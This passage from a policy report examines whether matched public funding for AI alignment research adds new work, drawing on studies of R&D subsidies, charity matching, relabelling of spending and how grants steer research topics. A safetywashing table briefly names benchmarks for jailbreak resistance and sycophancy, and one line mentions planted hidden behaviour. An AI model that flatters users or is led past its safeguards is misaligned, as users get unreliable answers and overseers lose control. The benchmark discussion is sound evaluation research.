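The Israeli, Italian and Czech results suggest that subsidies add research at small firms, but Wallsten's firms were also small and cut their spending. This is probably because the effect depends on access to money, and size is only a rough guide to that. The firms behind Wallsten's spending estimate could raise capital on a stock exchange. Bajgar and Srholec also concluded that financing constraints explained much of the difference between small and large firms.

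A change in British tax rules fits this explanation. The government raised the size limit below which firms qualified for more generous research tax relief. *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* compares firms on either side of the new limit and reports that a 1% fall in the cost of research raised research spending by about 2.6%. The paper attributes this unusually strong response to the firms near the limit being fairly small and short of finance.

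Ugur and Trushin (2022), in *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies*, used data on a much larger group of 43,650 British firms from 1998 to 2012. They gave more weight to unsubsidised firms that resembled the subsidised ones, until the two groups matched on measured characteristics. Subsidies increased research spending in small and young firms and in firms that did relatively little research for their industry. They had no significant effect in large, old and research-intensive firms, which received over 85% of the money. This method is weaker than a cut-off study because it cannot correct for unrecorded differences, such as a firm's unannounced plans, but its results agree with the cut-off studies on firm size.

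Ugur and Trushin argue that firms grow large and old partly because they are good at turning research into products. Such firms already do nearly as much research as would be best for society, so there is less of a shortfall for a subsidy to correct. The government cannot see how small the shortfall is, and the firm has no reason to disclose it.

The leading AI developers are large and research-intensive, though not old, and they can raise more money than almost any other companies. On this evidence, a government that paid one of them to do alignment research should expect the company to spend no more of its own money than before, and perhaps less.

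In most joint funding for alignment, the public money instead goes to universities and other outside researchers, and the company adds a contribution. The company cannot use the public money to pay its own staff, but its contribution can be money or computing power that it would have given to outside researchers anyway. A rich company is more likely to have had such plans. The studies of large firms are therefore a reason to doubt that the company's share is new, but they are little evidence about whether the public share is.

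Cash may also not be the main constraint. An alignment team inside a rich company can be short of chips or engineers because product teams have first claim on them. A public commitment to a joint project might protect some of those resources. This is a guess, since none of the subsidy studies examines how companies divide their budgets internally.

British rules already ask more of large companies. Ugur and Trushin list the shares of project costs that the government agency Innovate UK would pay:

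| Company size | Basic research | Industrial research | Experimental development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 employees | 100% | 70% | 45% |
| 50 to 249 employees | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| 250 employees or more | 100% | 50% | 25% |

When the government pays 25% of a project's cost, a match adds more research than paying in full as long as fewer than 75% of the projects would have gone ahead anyway. When it pays 100%, it loses the full cost of every project that the company would have done without help.

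The generous rate for basic research reflects the view that companies neglect it. But Ugur and Trushin found that subsidies had a smaller effect on basic research than on applied research, or no effect. They suggest that firms dislike uncertain returns so much that a subsidy does not persuade them to take on basic research. Other studies they cite disagree, and some find that subsidies add most in basic research. If Ugur and Trushin are right, a subsidy may not be enough to interest a company in alignment theory, and paying university researchers directly looks like the safer choice.

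### Averages across many studies

Several researchers have combined results from many programmes, since any single one can be unusual. According to Ugur and Trushin, existing reviews imply that about 40% to 45% of estimates show either no increase in companies' own spending or a fall. One of those reviews is the later, published version of the survey by Alonso-Borrego and colleagues, so the figure partly repeats their count. The figure also combines estimates of no effect on company spending, where the subsidy still adds its full value to research, with estimates of a fall, where the subsidy adds nothing if company spending drops by the same amount.

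A meta-regression treats each published estimate as a data point and tests how the estimates vary with the method, the kind of firm and the precision of the study. Dimos and Pugh (2016) used this approach in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* to combine 52 studies of individual firms. They rejected the idea that subsidies, on average, crowd out private research, but found no evidence that subsidies add much to it.

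Much of their work went into correcting for publication bias. Researchers and journals prefer clear results, so a study that finds no effect is less likely to be published. A small, imprecise study reaches statistical significance only if its estimate is large, so if small studies with insignificant results go unpublished, those that remain will show bigger effects than the large studies do. A meta-regression measures how fast estimates grow as precision falls and uses that to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find.

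In a later paper, *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies*, Dimos, Pugh and colleagues (2022) found positive publication bias in three of their four models of the subsidy studies, and signs that the bias had increased over time. After correcting for it, they estimated that an extra dollar of public support leads companies to spend about 7.5 cents more of their own money.

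The studies that reported results in a comparable form implied that a 1% rise in public support raises company research spending by about 0.015%. Support was worth about 20% of company spending, which gives the 7.5 cents per dollar of support (0.015 / 0.2 = 0.075).

The subsidy result uses 32 estimates from only six studies, and it depends on the model chosen. When Dimos and colleagues assumed that the effect and the bias had stayed the same over the years, the response fell from about 0.015% to 0.003%, which by the same calculation would be 1.5 cents. They preferred the higher figure because its model fitted the data better. Both averages are close to zero and far below the dollar that a fully additional one-for-one match would bring in.

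Dimos and colleagues also found weak evidence that subsidies work less well in small firms, the opposite of what the individual studies suggest. Only one of their four models showed this, and the other three showed no significant difference. They compared studies that sampled only small firms with studies that sampled others, and those studies also differ in country, period and type of scheme. The Czech and Italian studies compared small and large firms within one programme, which is a fairer test and deserves more weight, though the question is still open.

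Recent reviews are more optimistic. In *The impact of R&D policies*, written for the Finnish economics institute Labore, Fornaro (2026) reviewed about 20 years of research and concluded that both subsidies and tax credits lead companies to spend more of their own money on research. Effects on innovation and productivity were less certain and could take many years to appear. Fornaro also described an earlier review in which older studies tended to find crowding out and newer ones did not.

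Newer studies have better data and methods, and agencies may have learned to choose projects that need help, which could explain that trend. Journals may also have become more likely to publish positive findings. Dimos and colleagues found that this bias grew, and that the effect of subsidies also grew after they corrected for it. Fornaro does not correct for publication bias and warns that it may affect his conclusions. His survey also includes many studies of tax credits and of small firms, so it is weaker evidence about grants to large companies.

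Spending figures don't include the cost of applying. Fornaro cites a 2026 study by Takalo and colleagues, which estimated that application costs made Finland's direct subsidies a net loss to society, while its tax credits were a net gain. A matching requirement adds the work of finding a partner and negotiating a contract.

### Experiments with matched donations

In the subsidy studies, companies receive public money, but in a pooled fund they are more like donors. Economists have tested matching with donors in randomised trials.

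*Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) reports an experiment in which an American political charity wrote to about 50,000 previous donors. Some letters made an ordinary appeal, while others said that a wealthy donor would add one, two or three dollars to every dollar given. Offering a match raised donations per letter by 19%, not counting the matching money, and made people 22% more likely to give. Two-to-one and three-to-one matches worked no better than one-to-one.

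A 19% increase in donations is small relative to what the matching funder pays. If people would have given £100 without the match, they now give £119, and a one-for-one match costs the funder another £119. Each matching pound therefore brings in about 16 pence of new donations. At three-for-one, the match costs £357 for the same £19 increase, or about 5 pence per matching pound.

Huck and Rasul (2011), in *Matched fundraising*, compared matching with simply announcing a large gift. The Bavarian State Opera in Munich wrote to its regular audience to raise money for a social project. Some letters mentioned only the project, some added that a donor had already given €60,000, and some said that this donor would match gifts at 50% or 100%. The average gift was about €74 with the plain letter, €132 with the announced donation, €101 with the 50% match and €92 with the full match. Matching brought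 the opera more per gift once the match was counted, but people gave less of their own money than when the donor had given unconditionally.

One explanation is that a large gift from a well-informed donor suggests a project is worth supporting. A match conveys the same information but also lets donors reach a given total with less of their own money, so some of them give less. The result conflicts with the prediction that donors cut back when others give, though it applies to people who knew little about the project beforehand.

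The Alignment Project looks more like the opera's unconditional gift than like a match, because the British government committed its money before OpenAI and other backers joined. The opera trial suggests that an early commitment can attract money without a matching rule. It cannot show how much of the later money the government's commitment attracted, because nobody knows what those funders would have done without it.

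Neither trial carries over easily to companies or foundations, because both studied small gifts that people made in response to a letter. A foundation usually has an annual budget and a list of causes, so a match may lead it to move money from one grantee to another, or to give this year instead of next. A company's decision may depend more on publicity, regulation or access to researchers than on the price of giving. A large donor can also bargain, and a government that offers a generous match may end up matching a gift the donor had already decided to make. Still, the finding that higher ratios add nothing is a reason not to assume that a more generous match will attract more money.

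### When money raises pay

Even new money may buy little new research if there are too few people to do it. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most research spending goes on salaries and the number of scientists changes slowly. When a government spends more, employers compete for the same people, which raises salaries. Using American wage data, he found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves could be 30% to 50% too high. Employers that receive no public money must also pay more, and some respond by doing less research.

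Suppose 100 alignment researchers each cost £100,000 a year, so the field spends £10 million, and a new fund adds £2 million. If enough qualified people are waiting for jobs, the money pays for 20 more researchers. If competition pushes the cost of each researcher up to £110,000, the £12 million pays for only 109. In the second case, spending rises by 20% but the number of researchers rises by only 9%, so a study that measured only spending would overstate the increase in researchers.

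Later evidence is mixed. Fornaro describes a study of OECD countries by Wolff and Reinthaler in which subsidies raised research spending by more than research employment, as Goolsbee's argument predicts. But Fornaro and his colleagues found in 2020 that Finnish subsidies led to a lasting increase in the number of research workers. Pay can also rise for reasons other than scarcity. Howell and Brown found that small firms that won US energy grants gave raises mainly to existing staff, and more to those who had been there longest. They concluded that these workers had accepted low pay while the firms were short of money, and that the grants let the firms make up the difference.

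How far this applies to alignment depends on how quickly new people can enter the field, and there seems to be no good estimate of how funding affects the number who do. In the short run, universities have to compete with AI companies for a small group of experienced alignment researchers. If a grant pays university salaries, which often follow fixed scales, the shortage may leave posts unfilled instead of raising pay.

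The supply of alignment researchers is more flexible if a fund brings in people from other subjects, as the Alignment Project tries to do. A mathematician who switches to alignment adds to alignment research even if the total number of scientists stays the same, although mathematics loses the work that person would have done. Funding doctoral students can also enlarge the field, but only after several years.

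Donated computing power does not bid up salaries directly, which is one advantage of in-kind contributions. It can make existing researchers more productive if a lack of computing power is holding them back, but if the shortage is of people who know which experiments to run, extra computing credits will be worth much less to research than their list price.

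## Evidence that companies relabel existing work

Estimates of how much research a subsidy adds depend on what companies report as research. If a company moves a manager's salary from its general accounts to its research accounts, its reported research rises but its actual research doesn't. Fornaro describes an earlier review that found tax credits more effective in the short term and direct subsidies more effective over the medium to long term. Relabelling could explain part of the quick response to tax credits, because a company can reclassify costs faster than it can hire researchers.

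Relabelling is easiest to detect when a reward starts at a fixed threshold and the accounts show where the relabelled costs came from, as was the case with a Chinese tax break.

### A tax threshold in China

China's InnoCom programme lets certified high-technology firms pay corporate income tax at 15%, compared with a standard rate of 33% before 2008 and 25% afterwards. To qualify, a firm must spend a minimum share of its revenue on research. From 2008 the minimum was 6% for small firms, 4% for medium-sized firms and 3% for large ones. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used tax records from about 300,000 manufacturers a year to study how firms responded.

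The incentive at the threshold is strong because the lower rate applies to all of a firm's profit. A large firm with revenue of 300 million yuan and a taxable profit of 30 million pays 7.5 million in tax if it reports 8.9 million yuan of research. If it reports 9 million and meets the programme's other conditions, it pays 4.5 million, so the extra 100,000 yuan of reported research saves it 3 million.

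Unusually large numbers of firms reported research shares at or just above the threshold. Small firms clustered only at 6%, medium-sized firms only at 4% and large firms only at 3%, so coincidence is unlikely. Before 2008, large foreign-owned firms already paid low tax rates and did not cluster. They began to cluster at 3% once the government abolished their special rates.

Chen and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the number of firms reporting research shares well away from each threshold, and used it to estimate how many firms would have reported each share near the threshold without the tax break. Reported research in 2011 was about 10% higher than this estimate among small firms in the affected range, 17% higher among medium-sized firms and 25% higher among large ones.

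Chinese accounting rules made it possible to look for relabelling because they treat research as an administrative expense, alongside office salaries and business travel. When a firm relabels some of these costs as research, its other administrative expenses fall. At the research spending threshold firms had to meet to qualify, these other expenses dropped by 0.8% of sales for large firms, 1.3% for medium-sized firms and 1.4% for small ones. The drop for large firms equalled about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Firms showed no such drop at the thresholds that applied to other size groups.

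The firms at the threshold chose to be there and may differ from others, so these drops do not show how much research was relabelled overall. Chen and colleagues estimated this with a model in which each firm weighs the tax saving against the costs of real research and certification and the expected penalty for relabelling. They adjusted the model until 30,000 simulated firms reproduced the clustering, the drop in administrative expenses and the productivity gap between firms above and below the threshold. In the fitted model, relabelling made up 24.2% of the research that participating firms reported. The figure was about 4% for a firm at the 10th percentile and 42% for one at the 90th.

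Relabelled work made up 24.2% of all reported research, but a larger share of the increase. In the model, the median participating firm did 16.4% more real research because of the programme. If a firm with that increase also relabelled the average share, its real research would rise from 100 to 116 and its reported research from 100 to 154, so relabelling would account for about 70% of the reported rise. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) attributed only 30% of the increase to relabelling. The evidence that firms relabelled is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of how much they relabelled.

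The estimate assumes that the drop in administrative expenses reflects relabelling, but some firms may really have cut office costs or corrected accounts that had understated their research. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was genuine, their other results barely changed. They also fitted the model only to large firms, which do over 80% of the research.

A bigger limitation for matched funding is that the method detects only costs that were never research, so it misses real research that a company would have done anyway and now presents as a response to the scheme.

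Even with this much relabelling, the programme may have been worthwhile. Chen and colleagues calculate that it breaks even for society if doubling research at all research-performing firms raises each firm's productivity by 6.9%. They cite other studies that estimate this increase at about 20%.

### Tax relief in Britain

Britain offers tax relief on all qualifying research, so firms have no threshold to cluster around. The British evidence comes from HMRC, the tax authority, which inspects a random sample of small firms' claims in detail. Before these inspections began, HMRC estimated that error and fraud made up 5.5% of the relief in the small-firm scheme in 2020–21. The inspections raised the estimate to 24.4%, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023).

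The next round covered claims from 2021–22. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) reports that inspectors rejected 30% of claims entirely because the firm had done no qualifying research, and found that another 21% were too high. In hotels and catering, about 91% of the value claimed was invalid. Larger claims were more reliable, and 75% of those for over £1 million of spending were fully valid.

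Large companies appear to break the rules much less. HMRC estimates in its 2025–26 annual report that error and fraud made up 11.1% of relief in the small-firm scheme in 2023–24 but only 1.3% of relief for large businesses. The figure for large businesses comes from desk-based reviews, which may miss problems that a full inspection would find.

A low error rate is also weak evidence that the relief led companies to do more research. The relief covers all qualifying research, so a large company can claim for a laboratory it has run for decades without breaking any rule. The 1.3% error rate suggests only that large companies rarely pass off other spending as research.

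Confidential survey data offer another check, because firms gain nothing by exaggerating their research spending in them. In 2008, Britain raised the size limits for its more generous research tax relief, which lowered the cost of research by about 17% for firms that newly qualified. In the Office for National Statistics' survey of business research, these firms increased their spending by 15–20% relative to unaffected firms, so at least some of the response to the relief was probably real.

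Tax returns showed a response about twice as strong, in percentage terms, as the survey did. Relabelling could explain some of the gap, but the survey also counts research that does not qualify for relief, so the same increase in pounds is a smaller percentage of its total.

### Baselines, audits and definitions

As a safeguard, governments often pay only for growth over a baseline, such as a company's average spending in earlier years. The American research tax credit works roughly like this. This prevents a government from paying for research that a company already reported, but it does not prevent relabelling, because relabelled spending counts as growth.

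For example, a company's real research spending might rise from 100 to 102, but it would report 134 if relabelled work made up 24% of the reported total. A 20% credit on the reported growth would cost the government 6.8 for 2 of new research, compared with 0.4 if the company had reported honestly.

Chen and colleagues simulated a credit of this kind in China. They scored each policy by comparing the tax revenue it gave up with the real research it produced, with lower scores being better. The existing threshold scored 2.5. The credit scored 0.15 if firms reported honestly and 4.1 if they relabelled 24% of their research. The two policies scored the same when relabelling under the credit was about 14%. Chen and colleagues argue that a threshold can discourage relabelling because fewer firms apply, so inspectors can examine each one more closely. But firms relabel more when the reward is bigger.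 In one simulation with a 6% threshold, lowering the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points.

Baselines work especially badly for fast-growing companies. An AI developer that doubles its staff every year would exceed last year's safety spending even if the scheme had no effect. A baseline set as a share of the company's total research spending would correct for this, but the company could then meet it by labelling more of its research as safety work.

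More audits seem to help. HMRC increased its staff working on research claims from around 100 in 2020–21 to over 500, and it checked 17% of claims in 2023–24. It also began requiring details of each project and the name of a company officer responsible for the claim. Error and fraud in the small-firm scheme fell from 25.8% of relief in 2021–22 to 11.1% in 2023–24. Several rules changed at about the same time, so it is hard to know which mattered most. Checks also burden honest claimants, since the average one took 246 days in 2023–24.

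Auditors need a clear definition to check companies' claims against. InnoCom required firms to work in favoured industries and sell "high-tech" products. Chen and colleagues report that the list of industries was too broad and vague to exclude many firms, and that firms could easily influence which products counted. Job titles can be just as vague. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office listed the pay of managers who supervise research among the expenses that tax officials find hardest to check.

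### Why AI safety work is easy to relabel

AI safety work can be hard to distinguish from ordinary product development because the same work can make a model both safer and more useful. One example is training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop the method in 2017 as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. It later became a standard step in building commercial chatbots. A company that now counts this training as safety research can point to its origins, but it would need to do the training anyway to sell the product.

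In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how much popular safety benchmarks measure beyond general ability. They combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capability score for each model, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then correlated the models' capability rankings with their rankings on various safety tests. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

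| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people are likely to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
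| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability score captured about 71% of the variation in the tests behind it, so a typical one of those tests would have a correlation of about 0.84 with the score (the square root of 0.71). The first four safety tests therefore followed general capability about as closely as the capability tests did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability or to the computing power used in training. This means a developer could report better safety scores just by building a bigger model, which the researchers call safetywashing.

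This matters for additionality because companies already build more capable models for commercial reasons, so a government has less reason to fund research on a safety property that improves with capability. Ren and colleagues similarly advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will remain as models grow. Based on their results, a fund that paid for progress on sycophancy would be less likely to pay for improvements companies would soon have made anyway than one that paid for progress on TruthfulQA.

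The measure a funder chooses can matter as much as the topic. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration on the same set of exam questions. The Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20. A company could therefore improve its Brier score by releasing a more knowledgeable model that was no better calibrated.

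The study does not show that research on the highly correlated topics is worthless. Researchers use QuALITY to test ways of supervising models whose answers people cannot easily check, and a new method could improve supervision even if the benchmark measures ability. Researchers could detect that improvement by comparing the same model with and without the method, whereas comparing large models with small ones mostly shows the effect of size. Ren and colleagues agree with the reasoning for holding the model constant but argue that researchers and companies tend to abandon such norms once a benchmark becomes popular.

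The correlations also describe models from 2024 or earlier, such as Llama 3, and can change. Ren and colleagues think some older tests of robustness to misleading inputs once measured something distinct but no longer do. They left out areas without established benchmarks, such as detecting hidden behaviour planted in a model. A funder that required a low correlation would have no score for that work, or for most alignment theory.

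### Deliberate relabelling and honest disagreement

Ren and colleagues suggest three causes of safetywashing. People may assume that anything a safety team produces is safety research, companies may want to look responsible, and researchers may describe capability work as safety work to win grants. Ren and colleagues do not measure how common any of these causes is. The grant incentive matters for pooled funds because it gives university applicants the same reason to relabel their work that companies have.

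Companies can mislabel work without intending to deceive. HMRC's inspectors rejected or reduced about half of the small-firm claims they examined for 2021–22, but found signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of cases. Other cases involved mistakes and carelessness, sometimes encouraged by advisers who took a share of the relief. Those firms had a legal definition to follow, while AI safety has no agreed equivalent.

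Experts also disagree about what should count as safety research. Supporters of research on supervising very capable AI systems say people will need it to check work they cannot fully understand. Critics reply that it mainly removes an obstacle to building those systems, since developers also need good feedback to train them. Ren and colleagues largely side with the critics about current benchmarks. A company that funds this work as safety research may sincerely agree with the supporters.

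Timing can help separate deceit from honest disagreement about what counts as alignment research. The foreign-owned firms in China began to cluster at the threshold only after the tax break became valuable to them. Likewise, if a company called a project product development until a safety fund opened, and alignment research afterwards, the money probably influenced the label. A team that had called the same work alignment for years is more likely to believe the label is accurate. Penalties can deter deceit, but honest disagreement calls for a more precise definition.

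A baseline for an AI company would require several years of data on safety spending, measured under one definition and recorded before the company knew about the matching scheme. Public promises are a poor substitute. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, without stating the total, and it disbanded the team in May 2024. Counts of safety staff are not much better, because the company decides who counts as safety staff and the same engineers may work on both safety and products.

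Before announcing what it will pay for, a funder could instead ask each company for a confidential list of its current and planned safety projects, with the staff and computing power assigned to each. An auditor could later check whether a supposedly new project was already on the list. The list would be harder to manipulate than a single spending total, though a company that expected the scheme could still leave projects off.

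## How funding sources change what researchers study

When a company helps pay for university research, work on the topics it prefers can grow through steering, where researchers change topic because of the money, or through selection, where the funder picks researchers who were already working on those topics.

Suppose a field has 20 research groups of five people each. Ten study how to reduce chatbots' false statements, and ten study how to detect hidden aims in a model. A company that wants more work on false statements could persuade two of the hidden-aims groups to switch (steering), which would leave 60 people on false statements and 40 on hidden aims. Or it could pay five of the false-statements groups to hire five more people each (selection), which would make the numbers 75 and 50. Either way, 60% of the field works on false statements, so a count of papers by topic might not distinguish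 the two. But steering takes ten people away from hidden aims, while selection takes none if the new staff come from outside the field.

When companies choose which existing research to fund, a topic that none of them supports can shrink over a generation, even if no researcher abandons it. This can happen because bigger groups train more students and fill more academic posts.

### The price of a change of topic

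*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. The NIH funds projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also sets money aside for calls on particular topics. NIH staff told Myers that they use these calls partly to support areas where they have no active grants. If scientists could easily change topic, they would apply to whichever call offered the most money, but if changing is hard, a call will mostly attract people whose work is already close to it.

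Myers measured closeness with an algorithm designed to find related articles in PubMed, a database of medical papers. Two documents get a high score when both focus heavily on the same rare topics, so discussing the same unusual virus raises the score more than discussing cells. He compared scientists' past papers with the text of each call, which gave him about 20 million pairs of scientists and calls.

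Myers also had to allow for competition, because a call with a large budget attracts more applicants, which lowers each one's chance of winning. Scientists presumably guess how many rivals they will face, but Myers could see only how many people applied. He therefore predicted every scientist's chance of applying, largely from how close their past work was to the call, and added up these chances to estimate the competition each applicant would have expected.

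Depending on the version of the model, a one-standard-deviation difference in closeness changed the chance of applying by three to nine times as much as a one-standard-deviation difference in the call's budget. The effect was concentrated among the closest scientists. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for closeness had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

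Myers estimated that scientists would move one standard deviation further from their past work, a small change, only if their expected grant money rose about fourfold. In one of his examples, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, and a project one standard deviation further away would be a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus. An earlier version of the study, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of such a move at an extra $1 million a year.

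A grant's expected value is its size multiplied by the chance of winning it, so better odds can raise that value as much as a bigger grant can. To quadruple the expected value, a scientist with a 10% chance of winning $1 million would need either a 10% chance of $4 million or a 40% chance of $1 million.

The NIH's targeted grants were only about 9% larger than ordinary grants in the same area and period. In the groups that Myers compared, 47% of applicants to targeted calls won funding, compared with 50% of other applicants. The calls therefore probably drew mostly scientists already working on related topics. Myers also found that more productive scientists tended to pursue targeted grants, and this selection may have more than made up for the extra cost.

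Changing topics may be easier in alignment research than in biomedical research. A single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, while an alignment researcher can use the same computers and many of the same programming skills on a new problem. Doctoral students have little past work to abandon. But a learning theorist who moves to experiments on large models has a lot to learn. Habits of thought and personal interests also make scientists reluctant to switch, probably in any field.

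If the NIH estimate is even roughly right for alignment, a company that adds modestly to a public fund will not draw many established researchers far from their current work. OpenAI's £5.6 million added about a quarter to the Alignment Project's other funding, far less than a fourfold rise. The company's money could still affect which existing lines of work expand.

### Winners and rejected applicants in Sweden

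Myers's estimate comes from decisions to apply. To find out whether a grant changes what people go on to study, researchers have to follow the winners, the rejected applicants and similar scientists who never applied. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) follows all three groups for 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued between 2011 and 2018. The foundation funded 152 of the 1,234 applications it received.

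Comparing the three groups helps to separate the possible explanations:

| Comparison after the call | If the grant steers | If the call itself steers | If there is only selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners and rejected applicants | Winners move closer to the topic | No difference | No difference |
| Rejected applicants and similar non-applicants | No difference | Rejected applicants move closer | No difference |

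With selection alone, applicants' work would be closer to the topic before the call, but would not move any closer because of it.

Mancuso and Broström used software to compare the text of each funding call with the titles and abstracts of papers scientists published from five years before the call to five years after it. They matched applicants with non-applicants who had similar careers and whose earlier work was about as close to the call's topic.

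Rejected applicants moved 0.12 standard deviations further towards the topic than similar non-applicants did. Winners moved no further than rejected applicants. Winners also did not publish significantly more papers, so many extra papers on other subjects probably did not hide a shift towards the topic.

Mancuso and Broström conclude that the call for proposals, rather than the funding itself, changed what scientists studied. Writing a proposal gives scientists new ideas and contacts, and those who lose can look for money elsewhere. On this view, a targeted grant, much like a prize, influences many people who do not win it.

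Scientists who already planned to move towards a topic may be more likely to apply to a call on it, which could also explain the result. Matching on past papers cannot remove this difference, because plans do not appear in papers until later. Before the call, applicants' published work was not moving towards the topic faster than non-applicants' work, but that rules out only plans that had already produced publications. Comparing winners with rejected applicants reduces the problem, since both groups chose to apply, but with only 152 winners this comparison could have missed a small effect.

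It also conflicts with the American evidence. Mancuso and Broström note that in Myers's study, winners of NIH calls moved towards the topic more than rejected applicants, although the difference faded after about five years. The two studies cover different fields and measure closeness to the topic differently, and either could explain the conflicting results.

A survey experiment offers some evidence that grants change researchers' behaviour only a little. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered American academics hypothetical grants of random size and length and asked how each would affect their research strategy. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on others. Longer and larger grants also made researchers less concerned with speed. Most other effects were small, and grant design seemed to affect who would apply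 more than how they would work. Because the grants were hypothetical, respondents may have misjudged what they would do.

If the Swedish interpretation is correct, the people who write a fund's list of topics have more influence than those who monitor the grants, and they influence even the applicants who get nothing. A company could then affect the research agenda by suggesting topics for a pooled fund, even if it had no say in who won the grants. This is realistic, since Mancuso and Broström report that industry's preferences are an important basis for choosing topics in many targeted schemes.

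### When private money replaces public money

Because the Swedish foundation is an independent non-profit and the NIH is a public agency, neither case shows what happens when a researcher comes to depend more on companies. Babina, He and colleagues studied this in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, using records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017. They linked about 18,000 people paid from these grants to tax records, patents and publications.

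Babina and colleagues studied sudden, temporary cuts of at least 40% in federal funding for narrow fields. They compared researchers in those fields, before and after the cut, with researchers whose fields never had one. The cuts usually happened because the government had decided to spend more on another programme that year, so they did not reflect a judgement of the researchers or their subject. Comparing company-funded researchers with publicly funded ones would not have separated the effect of company funding on what researchers study from companies' choice of whom to fund.

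| Outcome for affected researchers | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| Total research funding | −14% |
| Private funding, in fields that receive any | +29% |
| Publications | −15% |
| Publications in basic research | −26% |
| Publications later cited in patents | +29% |
| Patents | Roughly doubled |
| Chance of founding a high-tech company | −80% |

The lost publications tended to be basic research in leading journals, while the additional patents tended to have few citations and to be useful in a narrow range of fields. The effects were larger among people who had not won a federal grant in the past two years and so were more likely to need new money. Research staff, who rarely decide what a project studies, showed no change.

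Companies also owned more of the results. The number of patents with a company among their owners rose by more than twice its previous average. Over 40% of company-owned patents belonged to a company that was funding the research, compared with the 1.6% that would have been expected if ownership were random. Babina and colleagues attribute much of the change to contracts. Companies' research agreements with universities give the sponsor broad rights over inventions, while federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish their results or start a business based on them.

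But the estimates imply that companies owned or co-owned only about one in eight of the additional patents. Universities and researchers must have held most of the rest, so sponsors' ownership rights cannot fully explain the increase. Researchers who had lost their grants may have patented more because they hoped to earn licence fees, or because patents help attract new sponsors.

The study is good evidence that a change in funding can alter what a given group of researchers produces. Babina and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between researchers, so companies' choice of whom to fund cannot alone explain the changes. But companies could still have selected among a researcher's projects. A professor with one basic project and one applied project might have lost the federal money for the basic one while a company paid to expand the applied one. The professor's output would then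 shift towards applied work without anyone starting a new line of research.

The effect of more company money is also hard to separate from the effect of less money overall. Babina and colleagues argue that a shortage of money alone should have reduced patents along with publications. Their argument is reasonable for patents, but a shortage could easily explain part of the fall in basic research.

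The rise in publications cited by patents, however, suggests that more of the remaining work was useful to inventors. A government that wanted research put to practical use faster might accept some loss of basic work in exchange, though it would not welcome the fall in the number of new companies.

The main lesson for matched funding depends on what happens to the public money. In this study, company money partly replaced federal money, whereas a match is supposed to add to it. The two cases become similar if a government treats company funding as a reason to spend less, as has happened in computer science. In 2004 the US government cut the budget for university computer science at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the military, from $214 million to $123 million. According to Babina and colleagues, one reason it gave was that companies were paying for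 more university research.

A matching requirement could cause the same shift even if total funding stayed the same, because researchers who cannot find a company partner lose access to the public money. There is little settled evidence on this. Mancuso and Broström mention studies suggesting that grants requiring an industry partner push academics towards less productive and less novel research, but they describe the evidence as far from conclusive.

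### How companies can influence a field by choosing researchers

Companies can influence a field by funding scientists whose views and methods already suit them, then leaving them alone. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this industrial selection. Even if the scientists are entirely honest, their approach becomes more prominent than it would have been without the companies' funding, because grants lead to publications and publications lead to promotion.

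The 2025 paper also describes industrial distraction, in which companies fund sound research on other causes of a problem their product contributes to. Google, Facebook and Twitter, for example, funded or assisted research on labels and prompts that discourage users from sharing false or harmful posts. Such research may be useful, but it directs attention to users' behaviour and away from the platform's design. The closest parallel in AI would be a company that funded research on people who misuse its models but not on what the models do unprompted.

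Three months later, the same four researchers published *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), which measured how common industry ties are in 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for cases in which any of the 1,210 authors had received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of them, or collaborated with its employees. They counted ties that fell within the journal's own disclosure period, which is three to five years.

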